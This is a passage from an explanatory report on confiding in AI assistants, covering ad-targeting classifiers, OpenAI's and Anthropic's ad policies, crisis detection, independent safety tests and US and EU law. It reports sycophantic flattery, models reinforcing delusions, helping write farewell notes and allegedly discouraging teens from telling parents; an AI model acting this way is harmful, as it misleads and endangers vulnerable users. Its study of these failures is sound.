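| Sensitive | 57,000 | 3,000 | 60,000 |
| Ordinary | 9,400 | 930,600 | 940,000 |
| Total | 66,400 | 933,600 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier leaves 3,000 sensitive conversations open to adverts and blocks 9,400 ordinary ones. Both errors look small as percentages. About 1 in 311 open conversations is sensitive, so an employee who checked 100 of them at random would most likely find none and might conclude that the system worked perfectly. To measure how many sensitive conversations the classifier misses, the operator would need to check a much larger sample or look for conversations that it had nearly blocked.

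Lurie and colleagues recorded adverts in at most 2.8% of their test conversations. At that rate, about 85 of the 3,000 missed conversations in every million would show one. The real rate could be higher now that there are more advertisers, and it would depend on what people were discussing. On a service with more than a billion weekly users, even 85 in every million would be a large number of conversations.

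The operator can make the classifier stricter, but it will then block ads in more ordinary conversations. Suppose a stricter setting catches 99% of sensitive conversations and wrongly blocks ads in 5% of ordinary ones. It misses 600 sensitive conversations and blocks ads in 47,000 ordinary ones. Compared with the first setting, the operator gives up ads in another 37,600 ordinary conversations to protect another 2,400 sensitive ones, or about 16 ordinary conversations for each sensitive one. A company that cares about its users might accept this, but its advertising staff would see the lost revenue much more easily than the protected users.

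The misses would also affect some people more than others. Grief is easier to recognise in "My husband died last week" than in a widower's question about how to cook for one, because his wife always did the cooking. People who hint at their troubles would therefore be more likely to see adverts than people who state them, and they may be the ones who find it hardest to confide.

The 60,000 figure also depends on how the operator defines "sensitive". If OpenAI decides that a passing reference to late rent is not sensitive, an advert beside it no longer counts as an error. A company could therefore report a very accurate classifier while showing adverts in conversations that many users would consider private.

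### OpenAI's case for free access

OpenAI argues that adverts pay for ChatGPT's use by people who can't or won't subscribe. ChatGPT is expensive to run, and advertising lets the company offer free users more messages and better models. OpenAI also argues that adverts can help people compare products, as long as the adverts stay separate from the answers.

The argument about access has some support in economic theory. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models a platform that offers several subscription levels and can show adverts. If a regulator caps the number of adverts, users suffer less from them, but the platform also earns less from improving its cheaper plans. A strict cap could therefore leave some users with a worse service overall. The model simplifies the market and does not show which effect would be larger for OpenAI.

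Users of OpenAI's Free plan can remove adverts without paying if they accept fewer messages and lose tools such as image generation. This is fairer than making them accept adverts or stop using the service. But Plus subscribers never have to make this choice, so people with less money give up either some of the service or some of their privacy.

The difference may go beyond the choice of plan. In their audit, Lurie and colleagues found that an account's odds of receiving adverts fell by 2% for every $1,000 increase in the median household income it was meant to represent. At that rate, an account representing an income $50,000 higher would have odds about 36% as high (0.98^50). The researchers could not explain the pattern. It may come from what the simulated users discussed or from advertisers' choices, and it does not show that OpenAI targets poorer people. They found no significant relationship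 with race, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

OpenAI said in March that few people dismissed its adverts and that the adverts had not affected its measures of consumer trust. The company chose and made these measurements itself, and it had a financial interest in the result. Low dismissal rates are also weak evidence of approval, because most people scroll past adverts they dislike. A better test would be whether users who see adverts confide less than similar users who don't.

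### Anthropic's case against adverts

A few days before the test began, Anthropic promised in *Claude is a space to think* (2026) to keep Claude free of adverts. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), this means that users will see no sponsored links beside their conversations, advertisers will not influence Claude's answers, and Claude will not include product placements that users did not ask for.

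Anthropic mainly argues that advertising incentives expand. Once a company depends on adverts, they become part of its revenue targets and influence its product decisions, and clear boundaries become blurred. It gives the example of someone who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertisers can explore causes such as stress or habits, while one with advertisers also has a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic thinks that even adverts kept separate from the assistant's answers would be a problem, because they reward the company for keeping people in the app.

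Since February, OpenAI has added countries, formats, types of advertiser and ways to track purchases, and it has narrowed its health exclusion. These changes are good evidence that the scope of advertising expands, but not that the answers have changed. The NYU Stern Center argued that advertisers would not be content with a clearly labelled box and that adverts might move into the answers. Sponsored Agents partly match that prediction, since a sponsor can now hold a conversation with the user, but only after the user clicks.

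Anthropic also benefits commercially from promising to keep Claude free of adverts. The promise helps to sell Claude, and giving up adverts costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI because most of its revenue comes from business contracts and subscriptions. Jason Snyder, privacy counsel at the NAI, an advertising industry group, notes that OpenAI's competitors used Super Bowl commercials to present adverts as a threat to chatbots. Altman called Anthropic's commercials dishonest and said the company sells an expensive product to rich people. Claude has a free plan, but far fewer people use it than use ChatGPT's.

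The commitment is also only a company policy. Anthropic left room to change it, saying that it would explain its reasons if it ever had to revisit the decision. A company without adverts still has commercial incentives, as the evidence on sycophancy and subscriptions shows.

### Hitzig's objection about candour

The economist Zoë Hitzig resigned as a researcher at OpenAI when the test began. In a New York Times essay, *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit.* (2026), she argued that users had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs partly because they thought it had no hidden agenda. She warned that advertising based on those disclosures could manipulate people in ways nobody yet knows how to understand or prevent.

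Hitzig did not object to all adverts, and she expected the first ones to follow OpenAI's principles. She worried that later ones would not, because the company was creating strong financial reasons to override its own rules. She compared this with Facebook, which had promised users control over their data and later weakened those promises.

Hitzig's objection differs from Anthropic's argument because it concerns disclosures that people have already made. Someone who confided in ChatGPT in 2024 could not have taken adverts into account. In terms of contextual integrity, OpenAI received the information under one set of norms and may now use it under another. The objection is weaker for new conversations, since users can now see the adverts. Users can also stop OpenAI from using past chats for advertising, but they have to find the setting themselves. OpenAI could meet much of the objection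 by excluding every conversation from before February 2026 unless the user agrees to its use.

Unlike the two companies, Hitzig had no assistant to sell, and she had worked at OpenAI. In her essay, she predicted where the company's incentives would lead, but she did not report that it was already manipulating users.

### Meta, Google and other companies

In December 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began using people's exchanges with its AI tools, including voice conversations, to choose adverts and posts across its social media services. Meta gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and later sees adverts for hiking boots. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports that the change excludes users in the UK, the EU and South Korea.

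Meta says it does not use conversations about certain subjects, including health, sexual orientation and political views, to target adverts. This addresses the gap in OpenAI's published rules, which limit where adverts appear but not what the company can learn from a sensitive chat. But Meta's policy depends on a classifier similar to OpenAI's, and Meta has not made clear how it decides what belongs in each category. A conversation about baby names might count as ordinary family talk even if it reveals a pregnancy. Users are also less likely to connect an advert with a conversation, since the advert may appear on Instagram days later. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, so each conversation it excludes directly costs it money.

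Participants in the same study, on how US women use AI for sexual and reproductive health information, feared that companies would use their questions to sell them related products. An advert on a shared phone or computer can reveal a private matter to another person even if the advertiser learns nothing.

Google has so far relied on search for its advertising. By May 2026, it could show adverts above, below and, in some countries, within AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results. These adverts come from its existing campaigns and auctions. In January, Fortune reported that Google had kept adverts out of the Gemini app, where people are more likely to have long personal conversations. Keeping adverts out of Gemini separates them from some personal disclosures but not all, since people also type their symptoms and debts into a search box. Google also has less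 need for adverts in Gemini while search brings in so much money, which could change if users move from search to Gemini.

Even services that show no adverts can send information to advertising companies. For *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan and Vekaria (2026) typed a sensitive prompt into 20 popular chatbots and recorded what their websites transmitted. Seventeen shared information with at least one other company, and 15 sent chat addresses or identifiers to advertising, analytics or social media services. An address does not usually let the recipient read the conversation, but it can show that one took place in a particular browser. Three chatbots sent readable pieces of both the prompt and the reply to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets website owners replay what visitors do on a page.

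## Safeguards built into the product, and whether they work

The simplest precaution for the woman with multiple sclerosis, credit card debt and a failing marriage is to use a temporary chat, which keeps her words out of training and advertising. But it only protects people who know in advance that they are about to say something private. Many conversations start with a question about a bill and reach the marriage twenty minutes later. She would also have to explain her illness again next time, even if she finds it hard to talk about.

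### Controls over the data

Memory controls let users decide what an assistant remembers after they have confided in it, for example by deleting a stored diagnosis or turning memory off. To use these controls well, users have to remember what they disclosed. The five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues suggests that people may tell an assistant with memory more than they realise.

With a separate space for health, she has to do less of the sorting herself. OpenAI gave ChatGPT Health its own memory and promised not to train its foundation models on conversations there. This fits the theory of contextual integrity, under which a note about her illness should stay out of her job applications. But her question about whether to tell her husband about the debt concerns money, marriage and health, and she would probably ask it in an ordinary chat. The separation also doesn't stop OpenAI from reading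 health chats or a court from demanding them.

Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that some of these prompts contain sensitive personal information.

Stronger protection would make chats unreadable to the operator. Messaging apps can do this with end-to-end encryption because their servers only pass messages along, but a language model has to work on the text. One solution is to run a smaller model on the user's own device. Another is to run a large model inside sealed hardware, as Apple does with Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in 2024. The user's device checks which software the server is running, then encrypts the request so that only approved servers can decrypt it. Users still have to trust the hardware, and researchers have broken into some similar hardware.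 Sealing the system would also limit safety measures, because the software could still display a helpline number but staff could not check whether a user was in danger.

Other tools warn users before they send identifying details. *Rescriber* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that highlights personal details in a prompt and offers to remove them or make them vaguer. The extension helped the 12 people in a study cut unnecessary disclosures.

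Such tools are better at catching names than indirect clues. In the most revealing conversation simulated by Wang and colleagues, a model given three guesses for each of 21 personal attributes got 15 right. Together, those 15 described a 43-year-old female medical practitioner who lived with her child, had anxiety and depression, and had received counselling in the past year. Keeping conversations short would not help much either, because length explained only about 4% of the variation in how many attributes a conversation revealed. A better tool would warn users about what their words imply. Because it would have to infer the same profile to do this, it should run on the user's device.

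### Admitting limits and asking for the other side

An assistant's replies can also protect users. Anthropic reports that Claude acknowledges its limits on high-stakes legal, medical, financial and parenting questions and recommends human guidance. In one lower-stakes case, a user asked for an estimate of their intelligence based on their writing. An older model flattered them, while Claude Mythos Preview replied that it didn't have enough information. Specific admissions like this are more useful than a standard disclaimer, because users can't tell which replies to doubt when every reply carries the same warning.

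When a user describes a quarrel, the assistant usually lacks the other person's account. The Decoder describes an example from an Anthropic study in which someone asks Claude whether their partner is being manipulative. If Claude agrees without asking questions, it could distort the person's view of the relationship. It could instead ask what happened just before the argument and how the partner would describe it. The answers would still come from the user, so the advice should remain conditional. Someone with a violent partner may also take a request for the partner's side as disbelief, so an assistant should ask about safety first.

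### Referrals for people with nobody to see

When a question is beyond the assistant, the usual safeguard is to recommend a professional. Common Sense Media, a US child-safety group, tested how Claude handles sensitive topics that teenagers bring to it and concluded that a general assistant can't reliably choose between giving information, listening and referring someone elsewhere.

Even a well-judged referral doesn't help someone who has already tried to find a professional, and some users told Claude they were asking an AI for this reason. A tenant with an eviction notice who can't afford a lawyer needs to know the deadline for replying, what to put in the reply, which local services are free, and which developments would make a lawyer essential. Giving this information is riskier than saying "see a lawyer", because there may be nobody to catch a mistake. But refusing can also harm the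 tenant, because the deadline still applies.

Developers need to test high-stakes advice on the assumption that the user has no second opinion. In April 2026, Anthropic said it planned such evaluations. Researchers at NYU and elsewhere have already had experts assess models' answers to 900 questions about personal security. They found outdated guidance, incorrect instructions and too many recommendations to buy security products. NYU proposes judging advice by what would happen if the user followed it. By that standard, a mostly correct answer with one wrong step could be worse than no answer.

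### Recognising a crisis

Claude's consumer service uses a small classifier to scan conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When it finds them, a banner directs the user to helplines in their region. Anthropic also offers a digital safety plan, a short personal guide to getting through such moments. According to Anthropic's protocol, the banner can also appear when someone is writing fiction about suicide or asking how to help a friend. These users may find the banner unnecessary, but they can easily ignore it.

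The assistant's reply matters as well as the banner. Anthropic trains Claude to stay supportive while encouraging people to contact someone, and clinicians generally want the conversation to continue. But Judd and colleagues (2025) found that one open model became less likely to invite further conversation as users showed more signs of risk.

OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards could break down in long conversations and that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. Its main response since then has been "safety summaries", which OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes as short, factual notes about earlier signs of danger. If someone says on Monday that they want to die and asks an ambiguous question on Wednesday, the model can use the note to interpret the question.

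In OpenAI's difficult test cases involving suicide and self-harm, the updates increased safe responses by 50% within long conversations and 39% across separate ones. The company did not publish the starting rates, so readers can't tell how often the model still failed. The summaries scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which suggests some contained errors. The summaries also add to the sensitive information OpenAI stores. The company says it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns, but its announcement gives no time limit and mentions no way for users to read or correct them.

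### OpenAI's figures on distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of serious distress and tested an update to GPT-5 meant to respond to them better.

| Area | Users in a given week | Messages | Reduction in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | Automated score, before and after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
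| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 39% | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 52% | 77%, then 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 42% | 50%, then 97% |

If the 2025 rates still hold, about 1.5 million of ChatGPT's more than 1 billion weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that small changes in method could change the figures considerably.

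Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. OpenAI's announcement opens with a larger improvement, the company's own estimate that replies fell short of its guidelines 65% to 80% less often. The clinicians' ratings are better evidence, though the clinicians belonged to a network that OpenAI assembled, and some members had also written ideal answers for the company. OpenAI again gave no starting rate. If GPT-4o had replied badly in 40 of 100 hard cases, a 52% reduction would still leave about 19 bad replies.

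The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. Two people guessing at random would agree half the time if good and bad replies were equally common. This disagreement limits how precisely anyone can score the replies, and an automated score of 97% mainly shows that the model follows OpenAI's guidelines.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic found severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality in about 1 in 1,300 Claude conversations, or 0.08%. This rate can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.07%, because Anthropic counted conversations in which Claude might mislead someone, while OpenAI counted users who showed signs of psychosis or mania.

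### What an independent test found

The broadest outside test comes from Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies AI behaviour. In August 2026, it published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. Automated judges scored the replies for 14 behaviours that Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

In Transluce's tests with simulated users, newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. The newest reinforced delusions or mania in 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. This large improvement supports OpenAI's claim of progress. But 36% is still high for a current model, even though Transluce made many of the simulated users deliberately difficult.

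Most of the remaining problems arose when users presented their situation as a task. Models helped with stories about suicide even when the details suggested that the story was about the user, and they sometimes helped write farewell notes. *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (Axios, 2026) reports that the same reply may urge the user to seek support and supply the harmful material. A test that only checked for a helpline number would pass such a reply.

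Transluce also compared the consumer chatbots with the developer versions of the same models. Apart from the banners, the consumer chatbots were not generally safer. Users therefore depend mainly on the company's training of the model for safety, and the product seems to add little beyond a helpline number.

### False alarms and unwanted help

Because serious crises are rare, even an accurate detector will raise many false alarms. Suppose 1,500 of every million users show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a week, as OpenAI's rate implies. A detector that recognises 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly, so about one alarm in eight is correct. OpenAI says in a footnote to its 2025 figures that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases.

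The harm from a false alarm depends on how the product responds. A novelist flagged by mistake can ignore a banner, but a message to her mother could cause panic. Human reviewers can prevent many such mistakes, but only by reading the private chats of people who are in no danger.

Recognising distress is also easier than predicting what someone will do. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* notes that risk assessments are poor predictors of suicide or self-harm. Robert Litman, who co-founded an early suicide prevention centre, estimated that only three or four in every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years.

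Intervention can also hurt people who really are at risk. A police visit may turn violent or lead to an involuntary hospital stay, and some people avoid helplines because they fear this. The Elon survey respondent who hid suicidal thoughts from a therapist had a similar fear. If people came to expect assistants to report them, some would stop confiding, and the assistant could not encourage them to get help. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

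### Trusted contacts and break reminders

A better approach is to get the user's consent before a crisis. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult nominate another adult, who must accept within a week. If software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then examine the case, and OpenAI aims for them to finish in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up, without details of the chat.

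This design respects the user's wishes and limits what the contact learns, but it only helps people who set it up. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reports that the setup could be difficult for someone already in crisis. Some people may not want to nominate anyone. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. She died before the feature existed, but someone who hides such thoughts from everyone close to her may be unlikely to choose one of them to receive an alert.

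It's also unclear whether the alerts are reliable. Trusted Contact builds on a system that notifies parents when a teenager shows signs of acute distress. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) covers a report that found failures in that system. The same month, Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after the product failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). For both Trusted Contact and the parental alerts, staff review a case before OpenAI sends an alert, but they may be overstretched. *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* (Pulitzer Center) describes a tiny group that can't keep up with disturbing ChatGPT messages, though it may not be the team that handles these alerts.

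Break reminders are much less intrusive. ChatGPT can suggest a pause during a long session, and the user can dismiss the suggestion. OpenAI hasn't said in its announcements whether people who see a reminder stop. The company could find out by withholding reminders from a random group of users and comparing them with other users on session length and how they feel a month later.

### Who writes and runs the tests

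Companies have begun to publish tests that others can use. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a test developed with more than 80 licensed experts. It covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies, so it is closer to what most people confide. *VERA-MH* (2026), by Belli, Bentley and colleagues, presents a clinically validated test of how chatbots respond to suicidal thoughts. Most of the researchers work for Spring Health, a mental health care company. Anthropic has announced $5 million in grants for independent, open-source evaluations of how AI affects well-being.

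Publishing a test makes it easier for others to challenge, but also lets developers train their models to pass it. Independent evaluators need access that companies control. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised patterns from real chats to make its simulated users more realistic, and Google also gave it special access to its systems. To earn the public's trust, Transluce released its transcripts, its scores and a template of its agreements with the companies. But tests with simulated users can't show whether a reply helped anyone.

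### Studying conversations without reading them

Researchers need data from real conversations to learn what happens in practice. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups study how people use Claude: a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May.

The researchers wrote questions, such as whether the assistant disagreed with the user, and Claude answered them for every conversation. The system grouped similar answers and dropped any group with too few people or conversations. The researchers received the size and a description of each remaining group, but never saw the conversations.

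The partners could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic. The company could review their work only for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and material that might help people misuse Claude, but it made the final decision on what data to share. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the company edited or removed groups covering 3% to 4.3% of conversations in each study. It also removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected poor wording had made them misleading.

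Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. They linked one group to a popular open-source software project, but not to any person.

Stanford found that more than half of the conversations it studied involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. People were most likely to bring such tasks to Claude when they wanted professional guidance, especially on law or money. In Oxford's early results, users were more positive when Claude was warm and pushed back more when it refused or disagreed. METR is studying how much time Claude saves programmers. None of these studies followed people who had confided in Claude to see how they fared.

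The protections also make rare harms hard to study. Anthropic estimates that in about 1 in 6,000 conversations, Claude shows severe potential to push users into actions they might not otherwise take. A sample of 250,000 conversations would contain about 42 of these. If they were spread across several topics, the system might drop every group as too small. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially, which will protect users better but hide more of these cases.

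Mistakes are also hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic warns that if researchers ask Claude to find a problem in every conversation, it will find one even where there is none. The partners tested their questions on WildChat, a public set of chats that they could read, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's data. The privacy reviews also made the pilot slow and expensive, so Anthropic doesn't yet know how far it can expand the programme.

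Researchers could also ask users to donate conversations and answer questions about what happened afterwards, then read the advice and find out whether it helped. But people with the most sensitive conversations would be the most likely to refuse, and those who agreed would often be sharing family members' secrets along with their own.

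## What the law requires now

Companies can change their own policies, including OpenAI's advertising rules and Anthropic's promise not to carry adverts. Legal duties are harder to avoid, but most apply to particular professions and industries rather than to everyone who hears a confidence.

### Professionals and assistants compared

The table lists the main duties in the United States. A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully in the interest of someone who depends on you.

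| Adviser | Confidentiality | Competence | Loyalty | Do these duties bind a general assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Federal health privacy law, state law, professional ethics | Needs a licence; liable for negligent care | Must put the patient's welfare first; limits on payments for referrals | Confidentiality: not usually, though some states protect health data. Competence: no licence, and liability is unsettled. Loyalty: no |
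| Therapist | As for a doctor, with exceptions such as a threat to someone's life | Needs a licence; liable for negligent care | Must not exploit clients or take on conflicting roles | Confidentiality: not usually, though Utah has rules for mental health chatbots. Competence: no, but some states restrict AI therapy. Loyalty: no |
| Financial adviser registered to advise on investments | Must protect clients' data and let them refuse some sharing | Duty of care, including suitable advice | Fiduciary duty, including disclosure of conflicts | All three: unsettled for personal investment advice, no for ordinary loans and budgeting |
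| Careers counsellor | Contracts and professional codes | Usually needs no licence | Professional codes, for members | Confidentiality: only the operator's own terms and general privacy law. Competence: no. Loyalty: no |

The legal gap between AI assistants and human confidants is widest for doctors and therapists, whose patients can complain to a licensing board or sue for negligence. Someone harmed by an assistant's medical advice can sue too, but a court would first have to decide whether the reply was a defective product, a negligent service or protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims over a companion chatbot after her son's suicide. The parties later settled, so no jury decided the claims.

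The law on careers advice hardly differs between human coaches and AI assistants. In most states anyone can work as a careers coach, and the ethical codes bind only people who join a professional association or hold a counselling licence. An unlicensed coach who suggests too low a salary is in much the same legal position as the operator of an assistant that suggests one.

Investment advice is the least certain case. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers people in the business of giving advice on securities for pay, but it exempts genuine publications. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied that exemption to newsletters that gave every reader the same advice. An assistant that recommends funds after hearing a user's age and salary gives more personal advice than that. Its operator could argue that subscribers pay for a general tool, not for investment advice.

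States have mostly regulated what a chatbot claims to be, which is easier to check than the quality of its advice. Since January 2026, California has barred AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. Colorado's new law also covers claims to be a dietitian or an attorney, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). An assistant that truthfully says it is not a doctor can comply with such laws and still give bad medical advice.

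### Why US health privacy law usually does not apply

The federal health privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) bind health insurers, the clearing houses that process medical claims, and health providers that bill electronically. They also bind "business associates", companies that handle patients' information on behalf of any of these. Whether the rules apply therefore depends on who holds the information. When the woman with multiple sclerosis describes her symptoms to ChatGPT, OpenAI is serving her directly and not working for her hospital, so HIPAA does not protect what she types.

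HIPAA could protect the same words if her hospital hired OpenAI to run an assistant for patients. OpenAI would then become a business associate and would need a contract limiting what it did with her data. HIPAA also gives her the right to a copy of her medical records, but it stops covering that copy once she uploads it to a consumer assistant.

The federal Health Breach Notification Rule fills part of the gap. It requires companies that keep personal health records outside HIPAA to tell users if someone obtains their data without their authorisation, including when the company itself shared it. ChatGPT Health, which can draw on medical records and wellness apps, looks more like a personal health record than an ordinary chat does. Congress would probably have to act to provide broader protection. *AI Chatbots as Companions*, a Congressional Research Service report (Greene-Sanders, 2026),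 mentions changes to existing privacy laws as one option.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. These tests apply to almost any company, including one that operates an AI assistant, but the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation.

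The FTC's case against BetterHelp, an online counselling service, is the closest precedent for the misuse of confidences. The FTC charged that BetterHelp had promised to limit its use of health data, then gave users' email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising. Under the final order, issued in July 2023, the company paid $7.8 million towards partial refunds. The order also bans BetterHelp from disclosing health data for advertising and requires it to tell the recipients to delete the data it sent them.

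An operator that made similar promises and then sent users' symptoms to advertisers would risk the same charge. The closest examples are the websites that Jazlan and Vekaria found sending parts of chats to an analytics tool. The precedent is much less useful against an operator that chooses the adverts itself, as OpenAI does, because the advertiser never receives the chat and the company discloses the practice.

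In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. Its announcement described chatbots as generally designed to communicate "like a friend or confidant". The FTC asked how the companies make money from engagement and how they use or share what people disclose in conversations. The inquiry is a study rather than a law enforcement case, and it focuses on children. The resulting report was still forthcoming in June 2026, according to *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (Miller and Swift, 2026).

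The agency's demands in October 2026 are more serious for the companies because they are part of an investigation into possible consumer protection violations. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas. Each is 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). On 26 October, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It has not accused either company of breaking the law.

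States can enforce their own consumer protection laws. On 14 October, eight states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and preys on vulnerable people while appearing compassionate. Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or friends. OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. If the states win, consumer law could come to govern how an assistant treats people who confide in it, as well as what the company promises about their data.

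### State laws on health data, therapy and companions

Some states have written more specific rules. The table lists the main ones in force in December 2026.

| Law | What it covers | Adverts and the sale of chats |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, My Health My Data Act (2024) | Data about a person's physical or mental health, including inferences | Consent for uses beyond the service requested; signed authorisation for a sale |
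| Utah, HB 452 (May 2025) | Mental health chatbots | Adverts in a chat need disclosure, and user input can't determine them; no sale or sharing of identifiable health information, with some exceptions |
| Illinois, AI therapy law (August 2025) | Therapy offered to the public through AI | Bars adverts for AI therapy, but has no rule on adverts in chats |
| New York, AI companion law (November 2025) | Systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship | No rule |
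| California, SB 243 (January 2026) | Chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs | No rule |

Washington's health data law is the most useful of these to users of general assistants, because it applies no matter who holds the data or what the product is called, and people can sue under it themselves. An operator may use a Washington resident's diagnosis to answer her question, because she asked for that service, but it needs her consent to use the diagnosis for advertising.

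Utah's law has the strictest advertising rules, but it covers only chatbots whose conversations resemble confidential therapy. It also applies only if the supplier presents the chatbot as able to help with mental health or a reasonable person would believe that it can. The reasonable-person test could bring in a general assistant, given how many people use one for support. Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026) notes that suppliers gain a legal defence if they keep proper records and adopt a detailed safety policy.

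Illinois allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy, and limits how they may use AI. The law clearly bars products sold as AI therapists. It may also cover an assistant that comforts a grieving user, because it defines therapy broadly enough to include services that "improve" mental health. At least seven other states have laws that deal only with mental health chatbots, according to Tobey and colleagues.

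In 2026, state legislators focused on companion chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Tobey and colleagues compared 12 state companion laws. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were in force by September, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All 12 require operators to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to refer people who express suicidal thoughts to suitable help. Ten also give minors extra protection, for example against manipulative attempts to keep them talking.

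Whether these laws cover ChatGPT or Claude depends on the state. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", which includes every general assistant. California's definition is based on what a chatbot can do, so an assistant with memory and a friendly manner may qualify even if its operator sells it as a tool. New York's is based on what the system is designed to do, so the operator of a general assistant has a better argument for exemption there.

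The newest laws also focus on children. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that a New York law signed on 28 October bans companion chatbots from using a dozen features with under-18s from 1 January. In September, California required developers to assess risks to children and submit to independent audits.

Few of these protections help adults who worry about what a company will do with what they confide. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) describes stronger bills that would ban companies from selling chat logs or using what people type for advertising. Such bans would do more for most people who confide in assistants than another reminder that they are talking to a machine.

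The federal government may also challenge some state laws. In July 2026, the FTC (2026) argued in a proposed policy statement that federal law overrides state AI laws that conflict with it. It gave as an example Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which concerns discrimination rather than companion chatbots. The International Center for Law & Economics replied that it knew of no state AI law that made it impossible to also comply with the FTC Act. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* found no meaningful argument in the proposal for overriding state laws.

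### European Union

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to special categories of personal data, including data about health, sex life, religion and political opinions. A company may not process such data without a specific legal ground, which for a consumer service usually means explicit consent. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that information can fall into these categories even if it reveals the sensitive fact only indirectly. Information about debt is not a special category, but the GDPR's ordinary rules still protect it.

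The Digital Services Act, which regulates online intermediaries, prohibits online platforms from showing adverts based on profiling with special-category data. Profiling means using software to evaluate something about a person, such as their health or financial situation. Online platforms are services that store what users provide and spread it to the public, as Facebook does, so the ban doesn't cover private conversations with an assistant.

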